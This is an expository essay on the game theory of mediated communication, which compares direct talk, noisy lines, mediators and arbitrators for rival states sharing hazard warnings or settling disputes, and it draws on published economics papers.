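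Direct talk fails the test at a bias of 1/4, because B always chooses caution of 1/2 while A wants only 1/4 at severity zero. A's loss there is 1/16, and one-third of that is 1/48, the difference between 1/12 and 1/16. At a bias of 1/8, direct talk passes. B responds to "minor" with caution of 1/8, which is what A wants at severity zero, so a mediator cannot improve on direct talk.

A bias of 1/5 shows what the mediator does in between. With a single message over a perfect line, "minor" can cover only severities below 0.1, and B loses 0.0608. The mediator can use this rule:

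- If A reports a severity of 0.2 or less, recommend caution of 0.2.
- If A reports anything higher, recommend caution of 0.6 with probability 15/16 and caution of 0.2 with probability 1/16.

Of every 100 hazards, 20 are in the lower range, with an average severity of 0.1. Another 5 are more serious, with an average severity of 0.6, but the mediator randomly gives them the lower recommendation. The 25 hazards that get this recommendation have an average severity of 0.2, so B is willing to follow it. The higher recommendation comes only after serious reports, which average 0.6. At a severity of exactly 0.2, A wants caution of 0.4, halfway between the two recommendations, so it is indifferent there and prefers to report honestly at every other severity. B's loss falls to 0.0533, for the same reason as on the noisy line.

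A line that scrambled one message in sixteen could produce the same outcome. Blume, Board and Kawamura did not describe their noisy line as mediation or prove that nothing could do better. Goltsman and colleagues show that there is usually a range of equally good rules.

The mediator has to use chance because A could replicate any rule without it. If each report led to one fixed recommendation, A would in effect be choosing B's advice from a list, and could send that advice to B directly. A mediator who only withholds details is also redundant, since A could leave them out itself. A mediator without noise can therefore only reproduce an equilibrium of direct talk, which matches the best possible mediation only at isolated biases such as 1/8 and 1/18.

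With a mediator, A's average loss is still B's plus *b*², so the two states agree on the best rule, unlike in the three-response game. But they agree only before A has learned anything. A state that has already found a hazard may prefer a different rule, and its choice might reveal what it knows. Two governments would therefore do better to settle the rule before either has a warning to give.

Jain and Roy give an exact formula for how much B loses by doing without a mediator. If the best single-message equilibrium has *j* messages, the gap is

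(2*j*²*b* − 1)²/(12*j*²).

The gap between B's loss under direct talk and its loss with a mediator peaks at biases where direct talk is about to support one fewer distinct message. The highest peak is 1/48, at a bias of 1/4, where a mediator cuts B's loss by a quarter. The next, at a bias of 1/12, is only 1/432. By this formula, a mediator reduces B's loss by more than a tenth only for biases between roughly 0.19 and 0.34. Below that range the two states do nearly as well by themselves, and well above it even the best mediator gets little information from A.

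### What an arbitrator adds

The best arbitrator in the severity model lets A have whatever caution it wants, up to a ceiling of 1 − *b*. At a bias of 1/4, B must set its level of caution to the severity plus 1/4, up to a maximum of 3/4. A has no reason to lie, because the truth gets it exactly what it wants for severities up to 1/2, and as close as the ceiling allows for anything worse. B's caution is usually higher than B would like, but it tracks the severity closely. A and B each lose 1/24 on average, which for A is far less than the 1/8 it loses with the best mediator.

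A mediator cannot copy this. If it recommended caution of 0.35, B would subtract 1/4, conclude that the severity was 0.1 and choose caution of 0.1. A would expect this and inflate its report. Since a mediator cannot make B reward A's honesty with extra caution, as an arbitrator can, it can only make its advice uncertain enough that exaggerating is risky for A.

Goltsman and colleagues also proved that an arbitrator in this model could not gain by adding noise. Suppose that, at a bias of 1/4, the arbitrator reduced B's caution by 0.05 for all severities up to 0.2, to bring it closer to what B wants. This alone would reduce B's average loss by 0.0045, but A would now exaggerate slightly to get the caution back. To prevent that, the arbitrator would have to randomize its decisions by an amount that grew with the reported severity, and keep randomizing them for every report above 0.2. The randomness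 would add at least 0.018 to B's average loss, four times the reduction.

The result depends on having a continuous scale of caution. In the three-response game, B's best arbitrator does need to toss a coin, because there is no response halfway between taking precautions and carrying on. It orders a halt after every report of "shared". After a report of "local", it orders precautions half the time and otherwise lets B carry on. A has no reason to lie, and A averages 1.5 and B 2.75.

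Both states would gain from a binding decision in each game. But once B hears the arbitrator's order, it will often be able to work out what A reported and will want to do something else. B would therefore have to give up control of its own programme in advance, for hazards that only its rival knows about. It is hard to imagine a government agreeing to that, which is why non-binding mediation matters, even though it is weaker.

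### How far two governments can get by talking longer

The direct-talk figures so far are for a single message from A. Real governments can talk over several rounds and create some useful uncertainty without a third party. Krishna and Morgan showed how in *The art of conversation* (2004), and Goltsman and colleagues describe the method when they compare it with mediation.

The two states need a source of chance that neither can rig. Suppose each names a whole number from 1 to 9 at the same moment, and they divide the sum by 9 and keep the remainder. If either state picks its number at random, all nine remainders are equally likely, whatever the other state does. This procedure is called a jointly controlled lottery. The states have to name their numbers at the same moment because a state that went second could choose the result.

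Take a bias of 1/10. A first says whether the severity is above or below 0.2. If it is below, B adopts caution of 0.1 and the talks end. If it is above, the lottery decides what happens next:

- With probability 4/9 the talks end there, and B adopts caution of 0.6, the midpoint of everything above 0.2.
- With probability 5/9 A goes on to say whether the severity is above or below 0.4. B then adopts caution of 0.7 or 0.3.

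At a severity of 0.2, A wants B to adopt a caution of 0.3. A could get this by saying "above" and then "below 0.4", but the talks might end early, in which case B would adopt 0.6. This risk is just large enough to make A indifferent between opening with "above" and opening with "below". At lower severities, A prefers to open with "below". B's average loss is 0.0300, exactly what it would be with the best mediator. With a single message, it would be 0.0308.

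The arrangement is weakest when the lottery ends the talks. At that point B knows only that the severity is above 0.2, and both states would gain on average if A said more. They have to stop anyway, because A would exaggerate at the start if it expected the talks to continue. As with the lost pigeon and the telephone, the arrangement depends on B refusing to hear information it would like to have.

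Goltsman and colleagues proved that a conversation of fixed maximum length can match the best mediator if the bias is 1/8 or less, but not if it is between 1/8 and 1/2. Their argument starts from the earlier test, which requires B to adopt caution of exactly *b* when severity is zero. In a face-to-face conversation, B must respond this way to every severity up to 2*b* and to none above. At a bias of 1/5, every hazard up to 0.4 would lead to caution of 0.2. But at a severity just under 0.4, A wants caution of almost 0.6. A would therefore behave as if the hazard were worse, since B's caution would then be between 0.4 and 0.7, much closer to what A wants, and the scheme fails. A mediator avoids the problem because it can give the low recommendation for a few serious hazards, whereas in open talks a state with a serious hazard would never let the conversation end that way.

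Longer talks help somewhat even when the bias is above 1/8. A second scheme of Krishna and Morgan's works up to a bias of about 0.35, so two rounds can convey some information at a bias of 1/4, where a single message conveys none. When Goltsman and colleagues wrote, nobody had found an informative conversation for a bias above about 0.35. They suspected that allowing unlimited talks would make no difference, but they had no proof.

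In the three-response game, more rounds of talk don't change the outcome. A's last message has the same weakness as a single message, so it has no effect on B's response. The message before it is then the last that could matter, and the same reasoning applies to it and to each earlier message. B gets 2 from any conversation with a fixed end, however long.

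## When a mediator adds nothing

The mediator does better than a hotline in the three-response game, but if B loses any one of the three responses, a hotline does just as well. The table gives B's average payoff in each case, with the same payoffs as before and the same even odds that the fault is shared.

| B can choose between | Direct talk | Best mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Halting and carrying on | 1.5 | 1.5 |
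| Precautions and carrying on | 2 | 2 |
| Halting and precautions | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All three | 2 | 2.5 |

Suppose B can't take precautions because its system either runs or doesn't. A then gains 3 from a halt if the fault is shared and 1 if it is local. A wants a halt in both cases, so it will give the mediator whichever report makes a halt more likely. The mediator can keep A honest only by advising a halt equally often after both reports, but then B learns nothing from the advice. The second row fails for the same reason, since A always prefers precautions to B carrying on.

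In the third row, B can no longer carry on, which has the same effect as the promise that B could not make. The two states then agree on the right response to each fault, so A tells the truth over an ordinary hotline. A law that made precautions automatic after a foreign warning might achieve this. It would be easier to believe than a promise because B's government would have to repeal it in public to avoid taking them.

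### Why two responses leave no room

With only two possible responses, a mediator can help neither state, whatever the payoffs and however many different facts A might know. We can call the responses "halt" and "carry on". When A reports to the mediator, it cares only about the chance that the mediator will then advise a halt. In some cases A wants that chance to be as high as possible, and in the others as low as possible. To keep A honest, the mediator must advise a halt with the same probability, *H*, in every case where A wants one, and with the same probability, *L*, in every case where A does not, with *H* at least as large as *L*. Otherwise A would sometimes describe a different case from the one it faces.

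Now take B's gain from halting instead of carrying on in each case, weight it by the probability of that case, and add up. Let *P* be the total for the cases where A wants a halt and *Q* the total for the rest. B follows both kinds of advice only if

*HP* + *LQ* ≥ 0 and (1 − *H*)*P* + (1 − *L*)*Q* ≤ 0.

Multiplying the first condition by 1 − *L* and the second by *L*, then subtracting, gives (*H* − *L*)*P* ≥ 0. Using 1 − *H* and *H* as the multipliers instead gives (*H* − *L*)*Q* ≤ 0.

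If *H* equals *L*, the advice does not depend on the facts. If *H* is larger, *P* cannot be negative and *Q* cannot be positive, so B is willing to halt whenever A wants a halt and to carry on whenever A does not. A can then tell B which it wants. A gets its preferred response every time, and B's gain over always carrying on is *P*, which is at least the *HP* + *LQ* it gets with the mediator. Cases where A is indifferent don't change the result, because A can divide them between the two messages without the mediator.

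With two responses, the mediator sets only one probability, so A faces no tradeoff. A third response adds a second probability, and A may have to accept a worse value for one to get a better value for the other. In the three-response game, a report of "local" protects A from a needless halt but raises the chance that B carries on.

The responses are easy to miscount, though. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2026) describes an innovator who offers a firm a bundle of projects. The firm either accepts or refuses, and only the firm knows how good its alternative is. Mediation can still benefit both sides, because a firm that accepts must also decide how much effort to put into each project. If only one project will pay off and the firm doesn't know which, it wastes effort on the others, so uncertainty makes the offer less attractive. A halt may be similar. If B also has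 to decide which systems to search for the fault, it has many more than two responses.

### A bystander can still gain

A mediator that can help neither A nor B can still serve someone else. Suppose B can only halt or take precautions, and a third country downwind of B's laboratories wants as many halts as possible. Over a hotline, A tells the truth and B halts for the 50 shared faults in every 100.

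A mediator could advise a halt after every report of "shared" and after half the reports of "local". When B hears "halt", it puts the chance of a shared fault at 2/3, just high enough for it to be willing to halt. A still reports honestly because, when the fault is local, it averages 1.5 by telling the truth and 1 by lying. B now halts 75 times in 100. The downwind country is safer, but A's average falls from 2 to 1.75, and B's falls from 2.5 to 2, the same as if it heard nothing.

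An international body run by worried bystanders might well prefer this rule. Nobody lies or disobeys, yet A and B would both do better by talking to each other directly.

### Too little conflict, or too much

Even with three possible responses, a mediator adds nothing if the two states agree too closely or too little. We can show this by changing only A's payoffs for a local fault. In the original game, A gets 0 if B carries on, 2 if B takes precautions and 1 if B halts needlessly.

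If B carrying on were worth more than 1 to A, A would no longer raise a false alarm to stop B. A would tell the truth over a hotline, B would always choose correctly, and a mediator would add nothing. An example might be a fault whose exposure would embarrass A if B halted for no reason.

If A valued a needless halt by B at more than 2, no mediator in this game could help. A would prefer a halt to precautions whatever the facts, so the mediator could deter false reports of "shared" only by advising B to carry on more often after "shared" than after "local". But B will follow advice to carry on only if it comes at least twice as often after "local" as after "shared". Both conditions cannot hold, so B takes precautions every time.

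The severity model has similar limits: a mediator gains B almost nothing when the bias is small, and nothing at all from 1/2 upward.

The upper limit exists because B's average loss can fall only if A's loss at severity zero also falls. Goltsman and colleagues show that honesty requires B's average caution never to fall as severity rises. B's caution must average 1/2 over all severities, so it can average at most 1/2 at severity zero. When the bias is 1/2 or more, A wants at least that much caution even for a harmless fault. A therefore can't do better at severity zero than if B ignored everyone and chose 1/2, so B can't do better on average either. Even an arbitrator with binding powers could do no better than to order caution of 1/2 whatever A reported.

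These limits apply when only one state has a secret. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2011) models a conflict where both do, and finds that mediation improves on direct talk when the conflict is intense or the uncertainty is large.

### Where on the scale the states disagree

So far the bias has been the same at every severity, but two conflicts with the same average bias can behave quite differently. Alonso and Rantakari (2022), in *The art of brevity*, study senders whose bias varies with the facts. The next table compares three conflicts with an average bias of 1/4, using their results for the second and third. Severity *t* is still equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

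| Caution A wants | Where the states agree | B's loss, direct talk | B's loss, best mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* + 1/4 | Nowhere | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 3*t*/2 | On harmless faults | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| (1 + *t*)/2 | On the worst faults | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The first row shows the familiar model, which suits a race. A wants B delayed by some amount whatever the fault, because a delay helps A by the same amount each time.

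The second row fits a state that worries about fallout. If B ignores the harm that an accident would do to A's population, the two states disagree more as the danger grows, but neither sees any need to act on a harmless fault. Direct talk then supports an unlimited number of messages. The top message covers severities from 0.27 to 1, the next covers 0.07 to 0.27, and each range below is about a quarter as long as the one above it. At a severity of 0.27, A wants caution of 0.40, which is halfway between B's responses to the top two messages (0.17 and 0.63). A is therefore indifferent between those two messages at 0.27 and has no reason to send the wrong one when the severity is higher or lower.

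No mediator, noisy line or longer conversation can improve on this for B. The result holds even if A's demands are far more extreme. If A wants three times as much caution as B would choose, the average bias is 1. B's loss is then 0.061, which is the lowest any mediator could achieve and well below the 0.083 B would lose if it heard nothing.

In the third row, A would use any trivial fault as an excuse to slow B down, but for a true catastrophe it wants the same thing as B. Even so, neither a mediator nor direct talk can get the catastrophic warnings through, because a state with a trivial fault would send the same warning.

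Alonso and Rantakari trace all this to the link with severity zero, which also holds for these other conflicts. In the second row, A wants no caution for a harmless fault, and direct talk already achieves that. In the third row, A wants caution of 1/2 for a harmless fault, and B adopts that level when it hears nothing. Only the first row leaves a gap at severity zero for a mediator to close.

Alonso and Rantakari extend the second result to states that agree at some point in the middle of the scale, provided the response A wants rises more steeply with severity than the response B wants. For example, A might depend on B's exports and want B to shrug off small faults but overreact to large ones. Their proofs rely on squared losses and particular forms of bias, and they say it is unclear how far a point of agreement is enough in more general settings. I expect few governments know the shape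 of their disagreement in detail, but they may well know whether they are arguing about a race or about fallout, and a mediator is much more promising for a race.

### A sender who does not care about the facts

Economists say that a sender has transparent motives when it cares only about what its rival does. If such a state always wants more alarm, a mediator can't help. Suppose, in the three-response game, that A gets 2 from a halt, 1 from precautions and 0 from B carrying on, whether the fault is shared or local. Every report must then give A the same average payoff, or A would always make the report with the highest one. Since A always prefers more alarm, the mediator can't vary B's response with the facts, and B always takes precautions.

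Mediation can work if A benefits from alarm only up to a point. Corrao and Dai illustrate this with a seller and three buyers, and the same numbers can describe a warning. Suppose B has three laboratories, two using design X and one using design Y. A knows which design has a fault, while the laboratories think there is a 1/4 chance that it is Y. Each laboratory pauses if it thinks there is at least a 1/3 chance that its own design is faulty. A wants as many laboratories as possible to pause and does not care which.

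If nobody speaks, the two X laboratories pause. Direct talk can't get A more than two pauses on average. All the messages A uses must bring it the same average number of pauses, and at least one of them must leave the chance of a Y fault at 1/4 or below, where exactly two laboratories pause, so every message A uses brings an average of two.

A mediator can use this rule:

- If A reports a fault in Y, say "it could be either" with probability 3/4 and "it is Y" with probability 1/4.
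- If A reports a fault in X, say "it could be either" half the time and "it is X" the other half.

After "it could be either", the chance of a Y fault is 1/3, just enough for all three laboratories to pause. Two pause after "it is X", and one pauses after "it is Y". A expects 2.5 pauses from either report, so it has no reason to lie. The occasional "it is Y" is bad for A, but it makes the more useful message believable.

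The gain from a mediator depends on what B initially believed. If the laboratories already put the chance of a Y fault between 1/3 and 2/3, all three pause without any warning. If they put it above 2/3, only the Y laboratory pauses. In that case, direct talk gets A one pause, and a mediator can do no better. It would have to offset any better result with a worse one, but every belief produces at least one pause.

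Corrao and Dai turn this into a general test. Mediation can help A only if, as B's belief moves steadily in one direction from its prior, A's payoff first rises above what direct talk gives A and then falls below it. When B has a finite number of responses, this condition is also sufficient for nearly all priors. An earlier draft, Corrao and Dai (2023), *Communication Protocols under Transparent Motives*, gives a simpler version for hazards with two possible states, in which mediation can help A only if A cannot beat direct talk by always overstating or always understating the facts. In the laboratory example, a believed claim of "Y" would pause one laboratory and a believed claim of "X" would pause two, so neither beats direct talk.

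A similar pattern appears when B does nothing if it is unsure. In a lobbying model, Corrao and Dai suppose a policymaker adopts a policy only if fairly confident that it suits the facts, and otherwise keeps the status quo. The lobbyist prefers some policies to others but likes the status quo least, so it must not push so hard for its favourite that the policymaker adopts nothing. Mediation helps over a wider range of prior beliefs when the wrong policy does more harm. The equivalent for a warning would be a hazard with several expensive remedies, each useless if the fault is not the one it is meant to fix.

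Even then, a mediator gets A less than inspection would. If the mediator could check which design was faulty, A could get 2.75 pauses on average instead of 2.5. Corrao and Dai prove that when motives are transparent and a checked report would get A more than direct talk does, an unchecked report to a mediator always gets A less than the checked report would.

### What a warning needs before a mediator can help

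A mediator can help even where a hotline conveys nothing, as in the three-response game and in the conflicts that Ivanov (2014), in *Beneficial mediated communication in cheap talk*, identifies. When only A has a secret, two governments could work through these questions before they set anything up:

- Is proof unavailable, or too slow? If A can show B the fault in time, it should.
- Does B have at least three responses worth distinguishing, including choices about how to carry out a halt?
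- Would A sometimes mislead B over a hotline? If not, the hotline is enough.
- Is there some reaction that A would regret provoking? A mediator can't discipline a state that welcomes every overreaction.
- If the fault were harmless, would A want B to be less cautious than B would be if it heard nothing? In the severity models, a mediator has nothing to offer if the answer is no, or if direct talk already gives A the response it wants in that case.

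## Mediation when both states hold secrets

Real rivals rarely resemble those in the earlier games, where A had all the information and B made all the decisions. Two states racing to develop a technology may each be hiding past accidents, and each must decide how fast to continue. A mediator receives a confidential report from each government and advises both. Either government can lie to the mediator, ignore its advice, or do both.

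Hörner and colleagues analyse a similar case in the 2015 version of *Mediation and Peace*, though there the states are in dispute over something like territory and risk war.

### Two rivals who may be strong or weak

The two states dispute a prize worth 1. Each knows whether it is strong or weak, which could refer to its army or to its resolve, but not which the other is. If they fight, part of the prize is lost. Hörner and colleagues give general formulas, which the following numbers illustrate:

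- War destroys a fifth of the prize, leaving 0.8.
- Two states of equal strength each expect half of that from a war, or 0.4.
- A strong state expects 0.7 from fighting a weak one, which expects 0.1.
- Each state has a 60% chance of being strong, whatever the other is.

If each state knew the other's strength, the two could always avoid war by splitting equally when evenly matched and giving the stronger state 0.7 and the weaker 0.3 otherwise. When strength is secret, a strong state expects 0.52 from fighting (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4), so it rejects an equal split. The best division that ignores strength offers one state 0.7 and the other 0.3. The state offered 0.3 fights if it is strong, so peace holds only 40% of the time.

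When both states announce their strength at the same time, a weak state is tempted to claim that it is strong, and only the risk of war can deter it. In the best truthful equilibrium, two states that both claim to be strong fight five times in six. A public lottery decides whether they fight, and the states can run it themselves, like the one in Krishna and Morgan's conversations. Overall, peace holds 70% of the time.

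### Hiding weakness from a strong state

A mediator who hears the two reports in private can raise this to 80% with the following rule:

| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.7 for the strong state with probability 2/3, and an equal split with probability 1/3 |
| Both strong | Proposes an equal split with probability 4/9, and otherwise quits, so that war follows |

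The important entry is the equal split for unequal states. A strong state that knew its rival was weak would refuse it and fight for 0.7. But it gets the same proposal when its rival is strong, so it cannot tell which kind of rival it faces. Out of 100 disputes, A and B are both strong in 36, and the mediator proposes an equal split in 16 of those. A is strong and B weak in another 24, and the mediator proposes an equal split in 8 of those 24. When a strong A is offered half, it therefore puts the chance that B is weak at 1/3. Fighting would bring it an average of 1/3 × 0.7 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as the mediator's proposal, and A accepts. When the mediator offers A 0.7, A learns that B is weak, but it could get no more than 0.7 by fighting.

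This concealment makes bluffing less attractive. Under direct talk, a weak state that posed as strong would get 0.7 from every weak rival. With the mediator, it gets 0.7 from only two in three weak rivals and averages 0.63 against weak rivals. Because bluffing is less tempting, the mediator can deter it while letting fewer pairs of strong states fight, five in nine instead of five in six. A weak state now averages 0.42 overall whether it tells the truth or bluffs, so it has no reason to bluff.

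The two states cannot copy this rule in open talks. If a weak state admitted its weakness there, a strong rival would insist on 0.7. Weak states are also more willing to admit weakness to a mediator who may not pass it on.

On average, a strong state gets slightly less with the mediator than in direct talks (0.52 against 0.53), while a weak state gets more (0.42 against 0.38). Before knowing its own strength, either state would choose the mediator (0.48 against 0.47). In the 2011 version, Hörner and colleagues let each state accept or refuse mediation after learning its strength, and they find some equilibria in which mediation always takes place and others in which it never does. Here too, two governments would be safer agreeing to mediation before either knows how strong its position is.

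### Why binding power adds nothing here

An arbitrator whose decisions bind both states would also keep the peace 80% of the time. It would always award a strong state 0.63 against a weak one. The strong state would learn from this award that its rival is weak and would then want to reject it, so the arbitrator needs the power to enforce it. The mediator reaches the same average by sometimes offering 0.7 and sometimes 0.5, and a strong state accepts either offer voluntarily.

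Hörner and colleagues prove that, throughout their model, unenforceable recommendations prevent as many wars as binding ones. In the severity model, by contrast, an arbitrator could do better than the best mediator. In their 2011 version, Hörner and colleagues allow that the equality may depend on having only two levels of strength, so it is a weak basis for claiming that enforcement never matters.

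The mediator does need to be able to commit to quitting. When both states report that they are strong, it could always prevent war by proposing an equal split, since each would rather have 0.5 than fight for 0.4. But if it always did so, a weak state could average 0.55 by claiming to be strong, and no state would admit to being weak. Hörner and colleagues concede that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks. An arbitrator who cannot commit does even worse, because no arrangement exists that both states would agree to join.

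War must also follow if the mediator quits. In this example the mediator quits only when both states are strong, so each can infer from its departure that the other is strong, and they could then settle for half each on their own. Hörner and colleagues doubt that states that had struggled to agree with a mediator's help would negotiate again without one. The scheme depends on this assumption, which may be true of wars.

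### When the mediator prevents more wars

The benefit depends heavily on how likely each state is to be strong. Keeping the other numbers as they were, the formulas give these chances of peace:

| Chance that each state is strong | No talk | Truthful direct talk | Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 40% | 70% | 80% |
| 65% | 35% | 68% | 92% |
| 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

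When 70% of states are strong, even a strong state is too worried about meeting another strong one to refuse an equal split, so no communication is needed. At 50% or less, a mediator and direct talks do equally well. Bluffing is then so tempting that two states that both claim to be strong must fight every time. A strong state offered an equal split would therefore know that its rival was weak, and a mediator could not conceal this. Between 50% and 67%, a rise in the share of strong states makes peace more likely with a mediator and less likely without one.

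In general, whether a mediator does better than direct talk depends on two ratios. Let λ be the odds that a state is strong. Let γ be a strong state's gain from fighting a weak rival divided by its loss from fighting a strong one, both measured against an equal split. In the example, a 60% chance of strength makes λ equal to 1.5, and γ is 0.2/0.1 = 2. If λ is at least γ, an equal split keeps the peace without any talk. If λ is less than γ, the mediator does better than direct talk when λ is above γ/2 or γ is below 1. Hörner and colleagues also show that the states cannot match the mediator in these cases by lying some of the time, at least in a single exchange of messages.

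A value of γ below 1 means that war destroys a lot compared with what a strong state can gain from it. The danger then is that a strong state will pose as weak. Suppose war destroys 30% of the prize, a strong state expects 0.6 from fighting a weak one, and only a quarter of states are strong. If the mediator always proposed an equal split to two weak states, a strong state could claim to be weak, attack when offered half, and accept 0.4 when its rival was strong. It would get 0.55 on average, slightly more than the 0.54 it would get by being honest.

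The mediator prevents this by proposing a 0.6–0.4 split to two weak states one time in six and picking the favoured state at random. A state offered 0.4 then cannot be sure that its rival is strong, and an impostor sometimes settles for 0.4 with a rival it could have beaten. Peace holds 94% of the time, compared with 90% under truthful direct talk.

### When shuttle diplomacy adds nothing

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that a mediator who carries messages between two hostile states cannot achieve anything the states could not achieve by talking directly, as long as the mediator knows only what they tell it.

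The states have secrets about what war would cost them. In a version of the paper's example, A demands a share of a prize worth 1, and B either accepts or fights. A would win a war with probability 0.4 and lose 0.1 by fighting it. War would cost B either 0.1 or 0.5, and A considers these equally likely. B therefore expects 0.5 from a war if its cost is low and 0.1 if it is high. A can demand 0.5, which B will always accept, or 0.9, which B will accept only if its cost is high. The larger demand earns A 0.6 on average, compared with 0.5 for the smaller one, so A makes it, and war follows half the time.

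B wants A to believe that its cost is low, whether or not this is true, so A ignores what B says. This is the earlier problem of a sender that wants the same response whatever the facts. A mediator who blurs B's report doesn't help, because B will admit to a high cost only if doing so brings the smaller demand, 0.5, at least as often as claiming a low cost does. In that case, when the mediator advises A to demand 0.5, A still thinks there is at least an even chance that B's cost is high, and A prefers the smaller demand only if that chance is below 1/3.

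The theorem covers far more than this example. The two states can bargain by any procedure, exchange any number of messages, and use a mediator with any preferences. Fey and Ramsay show how the states could replace the mediator:

1. Each state announces its cost of war and a random number between 0 and 1.
2. They add the two numbers and keep the fractional part, which neither can rig.
3. They use the result to pick an outcome with the same probabilities as the mediator's rule.
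4. If either state then departs from that outcome, both reject the settlement and go to war.

The last step is an equilibrium because a state that expects its rival to reject a deal gains nothing by accepting it. But two governments are unlikely to reject a settlement they both prefer to war merely because one of them had departed from its prescribed strategy.

### What separates the two results

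In both models, either state can reject a settlement and go to war. The results differ because of what a state learns when its rival reveals a secret. In Fey and Ramsay's model, B's cost of war has no effect on what A would get by fighting. A can learn that war would be costly for B and still be willing to accept the agreed terms, since its own alternative is no better. In Hörner and colleagues' model, learning that B is weak raises A's expected payoff from war from 0.52 to 0.7, so A may reject a deal it would otherwise have accepted. Confidentiality is valuable only when one state's secret affects the other's expected payoff from war. Both groups of researchers attribute their differing results to this distinction.

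The mediator's discretion therefore offers protection only when one rival would gain more by refusing a deal if it knew the other's secret.

Fey and Ramsay's result also allows that a mediator with its own sources could still help. They mention Robert Gates, who in the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan showed both governments American intelligence and war-gaming results on what a war would do to them. Andrew Kydd has studied whether the parties would believe such a mediator. But Fey and Ramsay point out that an international organisation that relies on its members' own reports is in the same position as a mediator with no information of its own.

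They tested the prediction on records of 688 disputes from 1937 to the mid-1980s. Go-betweens who stepped in before anyone had sent a fact-finding mission had no statistically significant effect on whether a dispute ended (estimate 0.39, standard error 0.46). Arbitration and conciliation had an estimated effect of 0.68 (standard error 0.33). These estimates are too imprecise to show that go-betweens do less than arbitrators, let alone that they do nothing. The records also don't separate secrets about cost from secrets about strength, so they can't be used to choose between the two models. Experimenters have since run Hörner and colleagues' game in the laboratory, where they can control what each side knows.

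### Rivals who choose how far to go

States in a technology race can move a little faster or a little slower, as well as choose between a settlement and war. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies players who each have a secret and choose an action on a continuous scale. Each wants to do more when it expects the others to do more. The paper applies this model to competing firms that set prices and makes no claims about states or safety.

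A player's secret, called its type, affects how high an action it wants to take and how much it benefits when its rivals' actions rise. If the types that want higher actions for themselves benefit less from higher actions by rivals, no mediator can convey any information. To keep players honest, the mediator would have to assign high rival actions to the types that benefit most from them, which are the types that want low actions themselves. But players respond to high rival actions by raising their own, so the types that choose high actions must be the ones facing high rival actions. Both conditions can hold only if the mediator's advice conveys no information.

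Firms with secret costs are in this position. A high-cost firm wants to charge a high price, but it gains less when a rival charges more, because it earns little on each extra sale. Firms with secret demand are not in this position, because a firm with many eager customers wants to charge a high price and also gains more when a rival charges more.

Even then, mediation works only if some types are extreme enough. For two players, the lowest or highest type, whichever finds it easier to resist exaggerating, must differ from the average by more than

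*M* / (*ρφ*/(2(1 − *ρ*)) + *D*).

Here *M* is what an average type gains from a small rise in the rival's action, and *D* is how quickly that gain changes with type. *ρ* is how much a player raises its own action for each unit of action it expects from its rival, and *φ* is how much it raises it for each unit of its own type. Both *φ* and *D* are assumed to be positive.

Suppose two firms have no production costs, each raises its price by a quarter of any rise it expects from the other, and average demand is 1. Then *M* is 0.333 and the denominator is 0.167 + 0.25, so the minimum difference is 0.8. The mediator can help only if demand might be below 0.2.

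When the condition holds, the mediator can ask each firm whether its demand is above or below some cutoff. If both report low demand, it sometimes tells them so. A firm that reports low demand loses some of the benefit of its rival's high prices, but it gets useful information that it would not get by reporting high demand. Direct talk can't reward a low report this way, because the firms speak simultaneously and what each one hears does not depend on what it says. Each firm would then send whichever message raised its rival's price, so direct talk conveys nothing in this pricing example.

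### Two states with undisclosed accidents

For states, the action could be the level of caution, and the secret could be how bad a state's own accidents have been. A state with worse accidents presumably wants more caution for itself, but it is less clear whether it also benefits more from its rival's caution. If it is about to slow down and fears being left behind, it probably does, and a mediator might help. If its accidents have already left it unable to compete, it gains little from a rival's delay, just as a high-cost firm gains little from extra sales, and no mediator can help. For Dai and Merotto's theorem to apply, each state must also slow down more when it expects the other to.

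Hörner and colleagues' argument applies most directly when an accident is a sign of weakness. Suppose A has had a serious failure that will set it back a year. If B knew, it might race ahead instead of accepting equal limits on both programmes. A will therefore not admit the failure to B, but it might tell a mediator who sometimes proposes equal limits even after learning of such a failure. If the failure had only made A's government more eager to slow down, without changing what B could gain by racing, Fey and Ramsay's result would apply better, and direct talks would work as well as mediation.

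The model's numbers for peace and war do not apply to a race. A race has no fixed prize to divide, and if the mediator quits, the two states go back to racing, which they can stop at any time. The mediator relies on the threat of quitting to keep the reports honest, and that threat is therefore weaker than in the model.

A more basic difference is that in Hörner and colleagues' model, a strong state that never learns its rival is weak only misses a chance to take more of the prize. An accident, however, may come from a fault that both states share, so a mediator who hides A's accident from B might leave B running the same dangerous system. None of the three models includes such shared faults, since in each of them one state's secret reveals nothing about the other's. The mediator could try to describe the fault without saying who reported it, but with only two states reporting, B would know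 that any fault it had not reported came from A.

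## What makes a mediator believable, and what could replace it

The mediators in these games follow their announced rule because the models assume they do. A real mediator would be a person or an organisation with opinions and employers, and two rival governments would have to decide whether to trust it. The usual advice is to find someone neutral, but that word covers four properties that can come apart:

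- The mediator has no stake if it doesn't care how B responds to the hazard.
- It treats the states equally if its rule favours neither of them.
- It keeps confidences if B learns nothing about A's report except what the rule lets through.
- It is committed if it follows the rule even when breaking it would look better in the case at hand.

The schemes described so far depend on confidentiality and commitment. Equal treatment is hard even to define. In the three-response game, A and B prefer different rules, so a mediator who follows either rule consistently still favours one of them.

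*Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (Salamanca, 2023) calls a mediator biased towards a party if it commits itself to the rule that gives that party the highest average payoff. In the model, A knows which of two facts is true and B makes the decision. The bias usually makes no difference to the outcome, but it matters when the conflict of interest is large and A is unlikely to have a reason to lie. In that case, a mediator biased towards B can get information across, while one biased towards A passes nothing on, because any disclosure would hurt A on average.

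A might refuse a mediator who serves B, but B can learn from the refusal. Salamanca finds no equilibrium in which A accepts mediation when it knows one fact and refuses when it knows the other.

### Why a peacemaker may fail to convince

Having no stake can make a mediator *less* believable, according to Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*. His mediator advises B on whether A would fight over a disputed prize. The argument has four premises:

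1. The mediator knows something about A's willingness to fight that B does not, perhaps from its own diplomats or spies.
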